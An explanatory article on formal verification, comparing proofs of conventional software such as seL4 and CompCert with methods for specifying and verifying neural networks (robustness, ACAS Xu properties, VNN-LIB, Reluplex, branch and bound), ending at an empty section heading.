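# Can AI systems be formally verified against a specification the way conventional software can?

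## What formal verification proves about ordinary software

Formal verification is the practice of proving mathematically that a computer system, as modelled, meets a written specification on every input the specification covers. Computer scientists have proved compilers, operating-system kernels and other critical programs correct in this way. They can do the same for AI systems only in part. A trained neural network is a fixed mathematical function, so a precise statement about it is either true or false. For some networks, existing tools can prove some statements, such as that no small change to a given image alters the label the network assigns to it. For the large language models behind chatbots, nobody has proved anything like "this model will never help with a crime", because nobody knows how to write that requirement down precisely and existing proof methods take too long on networks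 of that size. Language models also pick their words partly at random, which complicates verification, though less than people often suppose. Much of the ordinary software around a model can still be verified with the older methods, which set the standard of comparison for verifying AI.

### Specification, model and proof

A specification is a precise statement of what a system must or must not do. It usually has a precondition, which restricts the inputs, and a postcondition, which the result must satisfy. Computer scientists write the precondition, program and postcondition together as {P} program {Q}, called a Hoare triple after Tony Hoare. It means that if P holds when the program starts, Q holds when it finishes. Suppose a program has to pick a position m between two others, lo and hi, as a binary search of a sorted list does at every step.

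```
d = hi - lo
h = d / 2      (dropping any remainder)
m = lo + h
```

The precondition is that lo and hi are whole numbers with 0 ≤ lo ≤ hi. The postcondition is lo ≤ m ≤ hi. The proof goes line by line. Since lo ≤ hi, the first line makes d zero or more. The second line halves d and drops any remainder, so 0 ≤ h ≤ d. Adding lo throughout gives lo ≤ lo + h ≤ lo + d. The middle term is m and the last is hi, so the postcondition holds.

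That argument uses only the precondition and the rules of arithmetic, so it holds for every permitted pair. Testing cannot match this even for three lines of code. If lo and hi are ordinary 32-bit numbers, the precondition allows about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pairs, and a machine running a billion tests a second would take about 73 years to test them all.

The proof is nevertheless about a model of the program, and here the model includes an assumption about arithmetic. Take the shorter program m = (lo + hi) / 2. It satisfies the same triple, by an equally short proof, as long as whole numbers can grow without limit. On a machine that stores them in 32 bits the largest is 2,147,483,647. With lo at 2,000,000,000 and hi at 2,100,000,000 the sum is too big to store, it typically wraps round to a negative number, and m comes out negative. The proof contained no mistake. Its model of arithmetic was wrong for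 the machine. (The three-line version survives, because none of its intermediate values ever exceeds hi.)

The specification can also omit something its author wanted. The one-line program m = lo meets the postcondition, even if the author wanted the midpoint. The specification has to state that requirement, because a proof only shows that the program meets the specification as written.

### Theorem proving and model checking

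Verifiers find proofs in two main ways. In theorem proving, a person writes the argument in a formal language and a program called a proof assistant checks it. The best-known proof assistants are Isabelle, Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq). A proof assistant accepts a proof only if every step is valid, and users have to trust only a small part of the program. The method can handle almost any property that a person can state and argue for, but writing the argument in complete detail is laborious.

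Model checking removes most of the manual work. An engineer describes the system and the property, and the tool explores every state the system can reach. It then either confirms that the property always holds or gives a sequence of steps that violates it. The method is limited by the number of states, which multiplies with every added component. Ten components with ten states each have up to ten billion combinations, and twenty have up to 10²⁰. This is called the state explosion problem. Programs with no fixed bound on memory are harder still, because most interesting questions about them are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer such a question correctly for every program.

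Automatic tools therefore leave out detail. In a career retrospective, Donaldson (2026) describes GPUVerify, a tool he and his colleagues built for programs that run as thousands of parallel threads on a graphics processor. It checks for data races, in which two threads access the same memory, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing fixes the order. Modelling thousands of threads is infeasible, so GPUVerify models an arbitrary pair and assumes that the others could have left any values in shared memory. If the pair cannot race even under that assumption, no pair can, and the program is free of races. But where a program's safety depends on what the other threads actually wrote, the tool reports a race that could never happen.

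A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved, and *complete* if, given enough time, it proves every true property it can express. GPUVerify's method is designed to be sound but not complete, as are most practical tools, because a false alarm wastes an engineer's time, while a false proof defeats the purpose of verification. But soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that returned "not proved" for every property would be sound.

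A sound verification method can still be implemented in a faulty tool, since the tool is itself software. Donaldson's group tested commercial equivalence checkers, which chip designers rely on when they sign off hardware. Their test program, Equifuzz, generated complicated designs that were equivalent to trivial ones by construction, then ran the checkers to see whether they confirmed the equivalence. Several major products had bugs, which the vendors have since fixed. Some products could not prove equivalences that held, and some could be made to prove false ones.

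### Two landmarks: seL4 and CompCert

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel cut down to the bare minimum, with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported what was to their knowledge the first proof that a complete, general-purpose kernel is functionally correct, meaning that its C code does only what the specification allows.

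The team worked with three descriptions of the kernel, from most to least abstract: an abstract specification of what each system call does, a much more detailed version with all the data structures filled in, and the C code. They then proved *refinement* between each level and the one above, meaning that every step the lower level can take matches a step the upper level permits. As a result, the kernel cannot crash, enter an endless loop or follow a null pointer. This holds whatever a program asks of the kernel, because the team modelled user programs as able to do anything, whether by accident or malice. A proof can therefore cover unpredictable behaviour, provided the model allows for all of it.

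The seL4 proof was 200,000 lines of Isabelle. It took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on seL4 itself and the rest on tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Most of the proof work went into invariants, which are statements that must remain true through every operation, such as that no two kernel objects overlap in memory. There were more than 150 invariants, and many depended on one another, which is why changes take so much work. One new feature altered less than 5% of the code but required about a person-year of new proof.

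Before the proof of the C code began in earnest, student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the code. Verification uncovered another 144. Many were simple mistakes. In one place, the code checked for "no interrupt" by comparing with the wrong value, though it used the right one almost everywhere else. Klein and colleagues add that many of the simple errors could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole.

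In 2009 the theorem depended on the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware being correct. The team also left out the 1,200 lines that start the kernel, so Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counted 7,500 lines of C as verified. On some processors the compiler no longer has to be assumed correct, because automatic tools prove that the compiled binary matches the C code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists as assumptions the correctness of the assembly, the start-up code, the management of memory caches and the behaviour of any device that can write to memory directly. The proof that secrets do not leak leaves out timing channels, which let an attacker infer a secret from how long an operation takes.

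Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, adds that the verification so far holds only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, and that it guarantees nothing if someone makes the hardware misbehave, for example by irradiating it. The proofs have grown to well over a million lines. He also says that nobody can prove the specification has every property its users expect, because expectations are informal. The team could prove particular properties of the specification, including that it enforces confidentiality, and the seL4 project has now extended that proof to 64-bit Arm processors.

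A proof about C code is worth less if the compiler then mistranslates it. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), presents CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C with a machine-checked proof that it preserves meaning. Write S for the source program, C for the compiled code and B for an observable behaviour, that is, whether the program terminates and which inputs and outputs it goes through on the way. The theorem is then:

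> If the compiler turns S into C without reporting an error, and S runs with behaviour B, and B is not a crash or other undefined operation, then C runs with behaviour B.

The development took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, three-quarters of which are the correctness proof. On a small set of benchmarks, the compiled programs ran 12% slower than those from GCC, a standard compiler, at its second optimisation level, so the compiler was still useful despite the guarantee.

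Because of the clause about errors, a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, as Leroy remarks. Testing has to establish whether CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile. The m = lo example had the same problem on a smaller scale.

The compiler has to assign a program's variables to the processor's few registers, which is a hard search problem. Proving the search routine correct would have been difficult, so Leroy left it unverified and wrote a small verified checker for its answers. Compilation stops if an answer is bad, so one can trust the result even though the routine is unverified. This approach is common in formal verification.

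CompCert's users still had to trust the formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions, the assembler and linker, the software that turned the Coq text into a running program, and Coq itself. They also had to trust the parser until 2014, when the project released a verified one. Leroy thought the formal definitions were the most delicate part to trust, since someone has to judge whether a formal account of C agrees with the printed standard and with what programmers do. According to CompCert's news page, the compiler passed qualification in March 2026 for a new onboard computer in ATR 42 and 72 aircraft, and for the first time the makers of critical avionics software could count the use of a compiler towards certification.

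### How rare this is

Almost no conventional software has a proof of this kind. Donaldson, who spent twelve years mainly on formal methods before turning to randomised testing, calls seL4 and CompCert "islands of success" in a field whose practical impact was very limited. Amazon Web Services runs a verified authorization engine, but its engineers report that as the code grew, their proofs became brittle enough to delay deployments.

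Size is the main obstacle to verifying mainstream operating systems. They have tens of millions of lines, and Heiser infers from usual error rates that each contains thousands of faults. Proof effort seems to grow with the square of the specification's size. If so, a specification a thousand times longer would take a million times the work. Splitting a system into modules reduces the work only if the modules are nearly independent, and those in a kernel are not. Language models that write proofs may reduce the effort.

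Asking whether AI can be verified "the way conventional software can" therefore means comparing it with a few small programs that experts designed with the proof in mind. Most of the software people rely on every day would not meet that standard.

### Code and weights

A neural network is a function built up in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x and computes f(Ax + b), where A is a table of numbers called weights, b is a list of numbers called biases, and f is a simple non-linear function. The commonest f in networks that people have verified is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero: max(0, z). The output of one layer is the input of the next. Training consists of adjusting the weights and biases until the outputs suit the examples. When it stops, the numbers are fixed, and so is the function. (In what follows "weights" covers the biases too.)

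A large language model is also a function of this kind, with a more complex design and billions of weights. It reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a raw score, or logit, zᵢ for every token i that could come next. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities, giving token i a probability of e^(zᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(zⱼ) over all tokens j. A separate step then picks a token, often at random.

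Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a pair of tiny networks that shows where the behaviour of such a function resides. Both have two inputs, three ReLU units and one output. The first computes

ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The last two terms always add up to x₂. The first term is x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger and zero otherwise. This proves that the network returns the larger of its two inputs for all inputs.

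The second network has the same structure but different weights, such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). Bollig observes that it is less clear what this network computes. A tester would probably guess that it also returns the larger input, with a small error, but for (−100, −100) it returns 0.07 instead of −100. All three units come to zero or below, so ReLU sets them to zero, leaving only the constant 0.07 that the last layer adds.

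The same program runs both networks. It multiplies, adds, replaces negative numbers with zero, then multiplies and adds again. An engineer could verify every line to the standard of seL4 and prove that the program never reads outside an array or gets a sum wrong. That proof would apply to the good network, the bad one and a third with random weights, because the weights are only data that the program reads.

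Donaldson and colleagues at Imperial College London and EPFL have begun a project called Keystone to build verified software for serving large language models. Donaldson points out that the task has a clean specification, which is unusual for a large system: the code must compute the mathematical function that the weights define, even after engineers optimise it for speed. Proving that the code meets this specification would be valuable because a fault in serving software could break the isolation between customers who share a processor. The proof would not show that the model's answers are true or harmless. CompCert's theorem has a similar limit, since it guarantees that the executable preserves the behaviour of the source program, including its defects.

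For conventional software, the remedy is to verify the source program as well. The counterpart in a neural network is the weights, which give a prover much less to work with. The seL4 team could take the kernel one function at a time, build on invariants its designers had in mind, and request code changes where a proof got stuck. Nobody designed the second network's 1.13, so a guarantee about what a network does has to be a proof about the function its particular numbers define.

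## What can be specified for a neural network

Most properties that researchers try to prove about trained networks have the shape of a Hoare triple. Let f be the function the network computes, P a precondition on its input, and Q a postcondition on the input and output together. The claim is then

for every x, if P(x) then Q(x, f(x)).

A counterexample is an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q. Both conditions must be formulas about numbers, because a network's inputs and outputs are all numbers. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that these formulas are mostly linear inequalities in practice.

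### The properties in use

The best-known property is local robustness. Take an input x₀, such as a photograph, and a small distance ε. A classifier is locally robust at x₀ if

for every x, ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε implies label(x) = label(x₀).

‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change in any single number of the input, so the formula lets every pixel change by up to ε at once. The formula does not require label(x₀) to be correct, so a network that labels every photograph "cat" is robust at all of them.

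No useful classifier can give the same label to every pair of nearby inputs. If a classifier uses two labels, there is a boundary between them, and two inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close together. Definitions of global robustness therefore usually compare output scores rather than labels. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) require that whenever two inputs differ by at most δ, each output score differs by at most ε.

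Output bounds are simpler. If every input number lies between given limits, so does the output:

l ≤ x ≤ u implies a ≤ f(x) ≤ b.

Monotonicity means that raising certain inputs never lowers the output:

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues give the example of a network that decides on loans. If applicant x′ earns more than applicant x and they are otherwise alike, written x ≤ x′, the network should not refuse x′ a loan that it would give x.

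Fairness between individuals has a similar form. If coordinate i holds a sensitive attribute such as sex, the requirement is

xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every j other than i implies f(x) = f(x′).

A lender could satisfy this requirement by deleting coordinate i, even if another input, such as a postcode or an occupation, reveals much the same information. A broader version requires similar people to get similar decisions, so the specification must define "similar". Other definitions of fairness compare approval rates between groups, so they are statements about probabilities.

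Monotonicity, fairness and global robustness all compare two runs of the same network, so a verifier has to reason about two copies of it, with twice as many ReLU units. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

The last property concerns a network that controls a machine. Let s be the machine's state, for instance its position and speed, measured so that the target state is 0. The network picks an action f(s), and the next state is g(s, f(s)), where g is the engineers' model of the machine. The machine is stable if it stays near the target when it starts near it, and settles back there. That is a claim about an unlimited future, but it follows from a condition on single steps. Engineers look for a continuous function V, called a Lyapunov function, that behaves like stored energy:

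V(0) = 0, and for every other state s, V(s) > 0 and V(g(s, f(s))) < V(s).

If this holds throughout a closed, bounded region that the machine cannot leave, and g is continuous, V keeps falling and the state approaches the target. This conclusion depends on g as much as on the network. Seshia and colleagues also give a rule for a whole vehicle with automatic braking: whenever the vehicle is moving, its distance from any obstacle exceeds Δ. This rule describes the car and the road, and they have no general way to turn it into a specification for the network inside the car.

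### An aircraft collision-avoidance system

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers originally stored its advice in a lookup table that took up more than 2 GB, which worried them because certified aircraft hardware has little memory. Networks trained to replace the table need less than 3 MB. Katz and colleagues used a prototype set of these as their test case. Each network has 300 ReLU units and takes five inputs:

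- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, relative to the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v_own, the aircraft's speed, in feet per second
- v_int, the intruder's speed, in feet per second

Two further quantities, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which of 45 networks to run. Each network outputs scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system issues the advisory with the *lowest* score.

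Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. In words, the third is that if the intruder is directly ahead and coming towards the aircraft, the advice is never "clear of conflict". As inequalities, it is

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960

imply

y_COC > min(y_WL, y_WR, y_SL, y_SR),

where y_COC is the score for clear of conflict and the other four belong to the turns.

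Angles run from −π to π, so ψ ≥ 3.10 means that the aircraft are flying in almost opposite directions. They approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more and are at most 1,800 feet apart, so less than a second remains before they meet. The formula is much narrower than the sentence. It does not cover a head-on intruder 3,000 feet away, and it does not require the turn to be in a sensible direction. A network that advised "strong left" on every input would satisfy it. The formula also does not establish that following the advice would keep the aircraft apart, a question Katz and colleagues left for later work.

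The second property shows how a specification can itself be wrong. It requires that "clear of conflict" never get the *worst* score when an intruder is about 17 km away or more and much slower than the aircraft. Katz and colleagues found violations in 35 of the 36 networks they checked, but the behaviour was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they can still favour turning even though the intruder is far away. The engineers didn't need to fix the networks, because the property was stricter than they wanted.

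ACAS Xu is unusually well suited to specification. Every input is a physical quantity with a unit, so "directly ahead" can be written as a pair of inequalities. The lookup table also provides a reference, so when a property about repeated "weak left" advice failed, Katz and colleagues could confirm that the network disagreed with the table.

### VNN-LIB

Such properties are usually written in VNN-LIB, a common format used by the annual verification competition VNN-COMP. A VNN-LIB file states the conditions a counterexample would have to meet, and the verifier looks for an input that meets them all. If it shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property.

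VNN-LIB 1.0 could refer to only one network at a time, so it had no direct way to express monotonicity or fairness. It also had no formally defined syntax, and different tools accepted different variants. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) gives the new version a grammar, a type system and a mathematical definition of what every query means, all formalised in the proof assistant Agda.

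Suppose a lender's network computes a score from an applicant's income, debts and savings. The following query looks for a failure of monotonicity in income. (It omits the opening line that gives the version.)

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A float32 [3])
  (declare-output B float32 [1]))
(declare-network f-copy
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C float32 [3])
  (declare-output D float32 [1]))
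(assert (<= A[0] C[0]))
(assert (== A[1] C[1]))
(assert (== A[2] C[2]))
(assert (> B[0] D[0]))
```

A and C are two applicants with the same debts and savings, and C earns at least as much as A. The last line is a query for a case in which A still gets the higher score. If no such pair exists, a higher income never lowers the score.

Version 2.0 specifications can also refer to values inside a network, and to two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after compression. The type float32 stands for the 32-bit numbers the network runs on. Using "real" instead allows the verifier to treat them as exact real numbers, but the result may not hold for the running program.

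The language is still limited. A query tests whether some input satisfies a list of assertions, which cannot contain "for every" or "there exists". Arithmetic is limited to addition, subtraction and multiplication. The language can therefore express the Lyapunov condition if g and V are polynomials or are themselves networks, but it cannot directly express a machine described by differential equations. Every input has a fixed size, so a single query cannot cover texts of every length. The grammar cannot express probabilities, and support for a network's derivatives is only a proposal.

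Adoption has been quick. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that every benchmark in the regular track came with a 2.0 version, though tools fell back on 1.0 when they encountered constructs they did not support.

### Concepts without a formula

A better specification language does not help if the author cannot state the precondition. In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied a network built by Audi that takes a camera image and computes where the car should go next. They wanted to prove that if the road bends sharply to the right, the network never suggests steering sharply to the left. The postcondition is easy to write because the output is a position and a direction. Nobody has a formula for the precondition, which would have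 to pick out the arrangements of pixels that show a road bending sharply right, even in rain, in low sun or with a lorry in the way.

This difficulty is built into the use of machine learning, because developers use neural networks for exactly the tasks they cannot specify. Xie, Kersting and Neider's *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* gives the example of stop signs. If someone could write down what all stop signs look like in pixels, they could program a detector directly and would not need to train one. Local robustness is popular partly because it avoids this problem. A person chooses a photograph of a stop sign, and the formula only has to describe small changes to that photograph.

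Both groups propose using a second network as the definition. Cheng and colleagues train a small one, the characterizer, on images that people have labelled according to whether the road bends right. It reads the values in one of the driving network's last layers instead of the pixels. Write n for those values, h(n) for the characterizer's answer and r(n) for what the remaining layers compute from n. The property becomes

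for every n, if h(n) = "bends right" then r(n) is not "far left".

Every image produces some n, so if no n violates the formula, no image does either. The verifier can therefore ignore the earlier layers and the millions of pixels in the input. But the formula also covers values that no real image would produce, and these can make the proof fail. Cheng and colleagues therefore restrict the formula to the range of values that the training images produce. While the car is driving, a runtime monitor has to check that the values stay in this range. For example, if one value lay between −0.1 and 0.6 in training, the monitor warns when it reaches 0.7.

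Researchers used images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway to prove that a neural network never suggests steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on such bends, and they suspect the network itself is the reason.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their successful proof assumes the characterizer is right about every possible image, not only the ones people labelled. If it misses a bend, the proof does not cover that image. They would then settle for a statistical guarantee, reduced by the probability of such a miss. I see no way to prove the assumption, because that would require a definition of a bend, which we don't have.

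The characterizer also needs the driving network's last layers to retain the relevant information. When Cheng and colleagues tried to train one to recognise vehicles in adjacent lanes, it did about as well as random guessing, probably because the driving network had discarded information it did not need for steering.

Xie and colleagues make the second network independent. In their example, f drives the car and g, trained separately, detects stop signs:

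if g(x) = "yes" then f(x) = "decelerate".

They recommend training g on different data, and preferably with a different design, so that the two networks do not make the same mistakes. If both fail to recognise a stop sign behind a branch, the formula holds for that image even though the car drives past the sign. They also suggest that regulators could publish reference networks. This would settle which definition to use, but that definition could still be wrong.

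In one experiment, Xie and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten kinds of German traffic sign, and tried to prove that whenever the specification network detected a given sign, the network under test gave the same answer. The verifier proved this every time, but they believe the proofs were empty. They had shrunk the images to 16 by 16 pixels, and the specification networks probably never detected the sign, which would make the claim true whatever the network under test answered.

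### Form and meaning in language models

For a language model, the input is a prompt and the output is a text. Some requirements on the text concern only its form. JSON, a common format for structured data, has a published grammar, and a short program can decide whether a text obeys it. A ban on certain strings is just as precise:

for every prompt p, every text y that the model can produce from p, and every string s on the list, y does not contain s.

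These requirements cover every output the model can produce, so they allow for the random choice of tokens, much as the seL4 proof allowed for anything a user program might do. But they are weak, because a pair of empty braces is valid JSON and a misspelled word gets past a list of banned words.

People mostly want a language model's text to be true, harmless or helpful, and nobody has a formal definition of any of these. A general definition of truth would need a formal account of everything the model might be asked about. Helpfulness depends on what the user wanted. Harm depends on what happens after someone reads the text. A paragraph on which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed can help readers avoid the danger, but someone can also use it to make the gas.

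A developer could follow Cheng and colleagues and use a second network to classify outputs as harmful. The proof would then show that this classifier never flags the model's output, so the proof would be only as useful as the classifier is accurate.

### Can language models write specifications?

Some questions of meaning have precise answers, such as whether a program sorts a list correctly, but someone still has to write the specification. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do it. They gave six models the description and a correct program for each of the 164 small programming tasks in HumanEval, a standard benchmark, and asked them to write a specification in the language of the proof assistant Rocq. One task is to sort only the list elements at positions divisible by three. A good specification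 for it states that the output has the same elements as the input, that the elements at other positions are unchanged, and that the elements at the chosen positions are in order.

Each specification first had to compile. Then a language model acting as prover, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had to prove that the specification accepted the correct output on every test case (about 756 per task). Finally, Yang and colleagues altered the correct programs to produce ten wrong outputs per task. A specification failed if the prover could show that the specification accepted any of them.

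| Model | Compiled | Passed every stage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 78.05% | 28.05% |
| GPT-5 | 67.07% | 15.24% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 59.76% | 14.63% |
| GPT-4o | 14.63% | 4.27% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.51% | 1.83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 7.93% | 1.22% |

The last column understates how many specifications were right, because a correct one still fails if the prover cannot find the proofs. Yang and colleagues wrote their own specifications for all 164 tasks and had experts review them. With the same prover, only 30.49% of these passed all the tests with correct outputs, slightly more than the best model's 28.05%. The compilation figures do not depend on the prover, and they show that even the best model failed on more than a fifth of the tasks. The study's newest models date from late 2025, so current ones may well do better.

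Testing against wrong outputs eliminated none of the specifications that reached this stage. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to the programs being simple, which leaves little room for an overly loose specification. The check was also lenient, because the prover attempted a proof only if it first judged that the specification accepted the wrong output. Every task also had a correct output to test against, whereas scoring a formula for "harmless" in the same way would first require people to agree on which outputs are harmful.

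## How a verifier proves a property of a trained network

A verifier has to find a counterexample or prove that none exists. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it. Proving that none exists is possible for a ReLU network because each unit is either *inactive*, with output 0, or *active*, with output equal to its input. Once the verifier fixes which units are active, the network's output is a linear function of its input, whose largest value is easy to find.

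### A network with two ReLUs

Take a network with one input, z, and two ReLU units:

p = ReLU(z)

q = ReLU(z − 0.5)

y = p − 2q

The input z lies between −1 and 1, and the property to prove is y ≤ 0.6. The verifier therefore checks whether any z in that range gives y > 0.6. The most direct method is to try every combination of active and inactive units.

| p | q | Inputs | Output | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
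| inactive | inactive | −1 ≤ z < 0 | 0 | 0 |
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ z < 0.5 | z | below 0.5 |
| active | active | 0.5 ≤ z ≤ 1 | z − 2(z − 0.5) = 1 − z | 0.5 |
| inactive | active | none, since z would have to be below 0 and at least 0.5 | – | – |

The output never exceeds 0.5, so the property holds. The same method would settle any linear property of any ReLU network, given enough time. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations, and an ACAS Xu network, with 300 ReLUs, has about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The problem is NP-complete, so probably no method avoids exponential growth in every case. Practical verifiers try to settle most of the combinations together by computing limits that hold for all of them.

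### Interval bounds

The simplest bounds come from interval arithmetic, which works out the smallest and largest value of each quantity in turn. Since z lies between −1 and 1, p lies between 0 and 1. Since z − 0.5 lies between −1.5 and 0.5, q lies between 0 and 0.5. The upper bound on y is then 1 − 2 × 0 = 1, which is above 0.6 and so too loose to prove the property, even though the property is true.

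The bound is loose because it combines the largest p with the smallest q. But p reaches 1 only at z = 1, where q is 0.5 and y is 0. Interval arithmetic ignores that both units depend on the same input, and in a deep network the resulting errors build up from layer to layer. It is fast, though, taking about as long as running the network twice.

Cutting the input range into pieces makes the intervals tighter. For z between −1 and 0.5, p is at most 0.5 and q is 0, so y ≤ 0.5. The pieces from 0.5 to 0.6, from 0.6 to 0.8 and from 0.8 to 1 give upper bounds of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. Four interval calculations therefore prove the property. Splitting the inputs works well for networks with few of them, such as the five of ACAS Xu, but halving the range of each of k inputs produces 2ᵏ boxes, far too many to check for an image with thousands of pixels. According to *The 6th International Verification of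 Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the verifier PyRAT splits the inputs on small problems and the ReLUs on larger networks.

### The triangle relaxation

A tighter bound has to retain the connection between a unit's input and its output. Suppose a verifier knows that z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The graph of ReLU then runs flat from l to 0 and rises from 0 to u. The smallest triangle that contains this graph has three sides:

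p ≥ 0, p ≥ z, and p ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The verifier replaces the ReLU with these three inequalities. Every pair of z and p that the ReLU can produce satisfies them, so any property proved this way holds. Some pairs that the ReLU can't produce also satisfy them, so the proof can fail even when the property is true.

In the example, the largest y needs a large p and a small q, so the inequalities that matter are

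p ≤ (z + 1)/2, q ≥ 0 and q ≥ z − 0.5.

For z up to 0.5, q can be 0, so the bound on y is (z + 1)/2, which rises to 0.75. Beyond that point, q must be at least z − 0.5, and the bound falls. The result is y ≤ 0.75, which is closer to the truth but still too loose, because at z = 0.5 the triangle allows p to be 0.75 when its true value is 0.5.

For a larger network, finding the largest output under such inequalities is a linear programme, a type of problem that has standard solvers and can be solved in polynomial time. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tested how much better calculation could help, using more than 22 years of processor time to find the best bounds that relaxations of this family can give. These bounds did little to close the gap between the images for which verifiers could prove robustness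 and the images on which attacks failed. Researchers have since devised tighter relaxations, some of which consider several units together, but these can be slow to compute. One took two to three hours on a graphics processor to check a single property.

### Splitting one unit

A verifier can also remove the relaxation's error by splitting a unit into its two cases. Suppose it splits the first unit of the example at z = 0.

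If z is negative, both units are inactive and y = 0.

If z is zero or more, p equals z exactly. The input of the second unit now lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the verifier still needs a triangle for q. The bound on y is z when z is at most 0.5, and z − 2(z − 0.5) = 1 − z when z is larger. Its largest value is 0.5.

The bounds for both cases are below 0.6, which proves the property. The verifier examined two cases instead of four because the bound for the second case was tight enough without splitting q.

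This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound, and if the bound is too loose to prove the property, it splits the problem and computes a bound for each part. It stops when the bounds prove the property for every part or when it finds a counterexample. Had the property been y ≤ 0.4, the second case would have pointed to z = 0.5, and running the network there would have given 0.5, confirming the violation. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that earlier verification methods were special cases of this scheme. They differ in how they compute the bounds and choose what to split.

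### Reluplex and mixed-integer programming

Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, came from the field of satisfiability modulo theories (SMT). An SMT solver determines whether a formula that mixes logic and arithmetic can be true. General solvers did badly on neural networks. Katz and colleagues tested two leading ones on eight simple queries about the ACAS Xu networks, allowing four hours per query, and neither solved any. Reluplex solved all eight, taking at most 93 seconds per query.

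Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. It gives each ReLU two variables, one for its input and one for its output. It starts with an assignment that may violate some constraints, then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU into an active and an inactive case only after repairing that ReLU five times. Each split also tightens the limits on other units, which often determines whether they are active or inactive. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was enough to determine the cases of all the others. If a case leads to a contradiction, Reluplex identifies the split that caused it and discards every later split.

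For the property about head-on intruders, Reluplex needed 52,080 splits and 28,156 seconds across 42 networks. That is about 1,240 splits and 11 minutes per network, out of a possible 2³⁰⁰ combinations. One of the harder properties, about a distant and much slower intruder, took 1.5 million splits over 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on four more. NeuralSAT, a current verifier from George Mason University, also uses an SMT solver's methods for handling cases, and combines them with faster ways of computing bounds.

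Mixed-integer programming expresses the two cases of a ReLU as a switch. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, add a variable s that must be 0 or 1, and write p = ReLU(z) as

p ≥ 0, p ≥ z, p ≤ us and p ≤ z − l(1 − s).

If s = 1, the last inequality becomes p ≤ z, so p = z. If s = 0, the third becomes p ≤ 0, so p = 0. In the example, l = −1 and u = 1, which gives p ≤ s and p ≤ z + 1 − s.

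A solver usually starts by letting s take any value between 0 and 1. Adding the last two inequalities then gives 2p ≤ z + 1, the upper side of the triangle, so the first bound is again 0.75. The solver next tries s = 0 and s = 1 separately, which is the same split at z = 0, and obtains bounds of 0 and 0.5.

The worst-case running time is exponential in the number of switches, but many units do not need one. If the input of a ReLU stays positive or stays negative over the whole input set, the unit is *stable* and the verifier can treat it as linear. Tjeng and colleagues first look for stable units with interval arithmetic, and use slower linear programmes only for the units that this leaves undecided. Computing the limits for only the small set of inputs in question also saves time. On one classifier of handwritten digits, their verifier took an average of 3.5 seconds per image and explored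 about two cases. When they computed the limits for all possible images instead of those close to the given one, it took 58 seconds and explored about 650. With many stable units, they could verify properties of networks with over 100,000 ReLUs.

### Linear bound propagation

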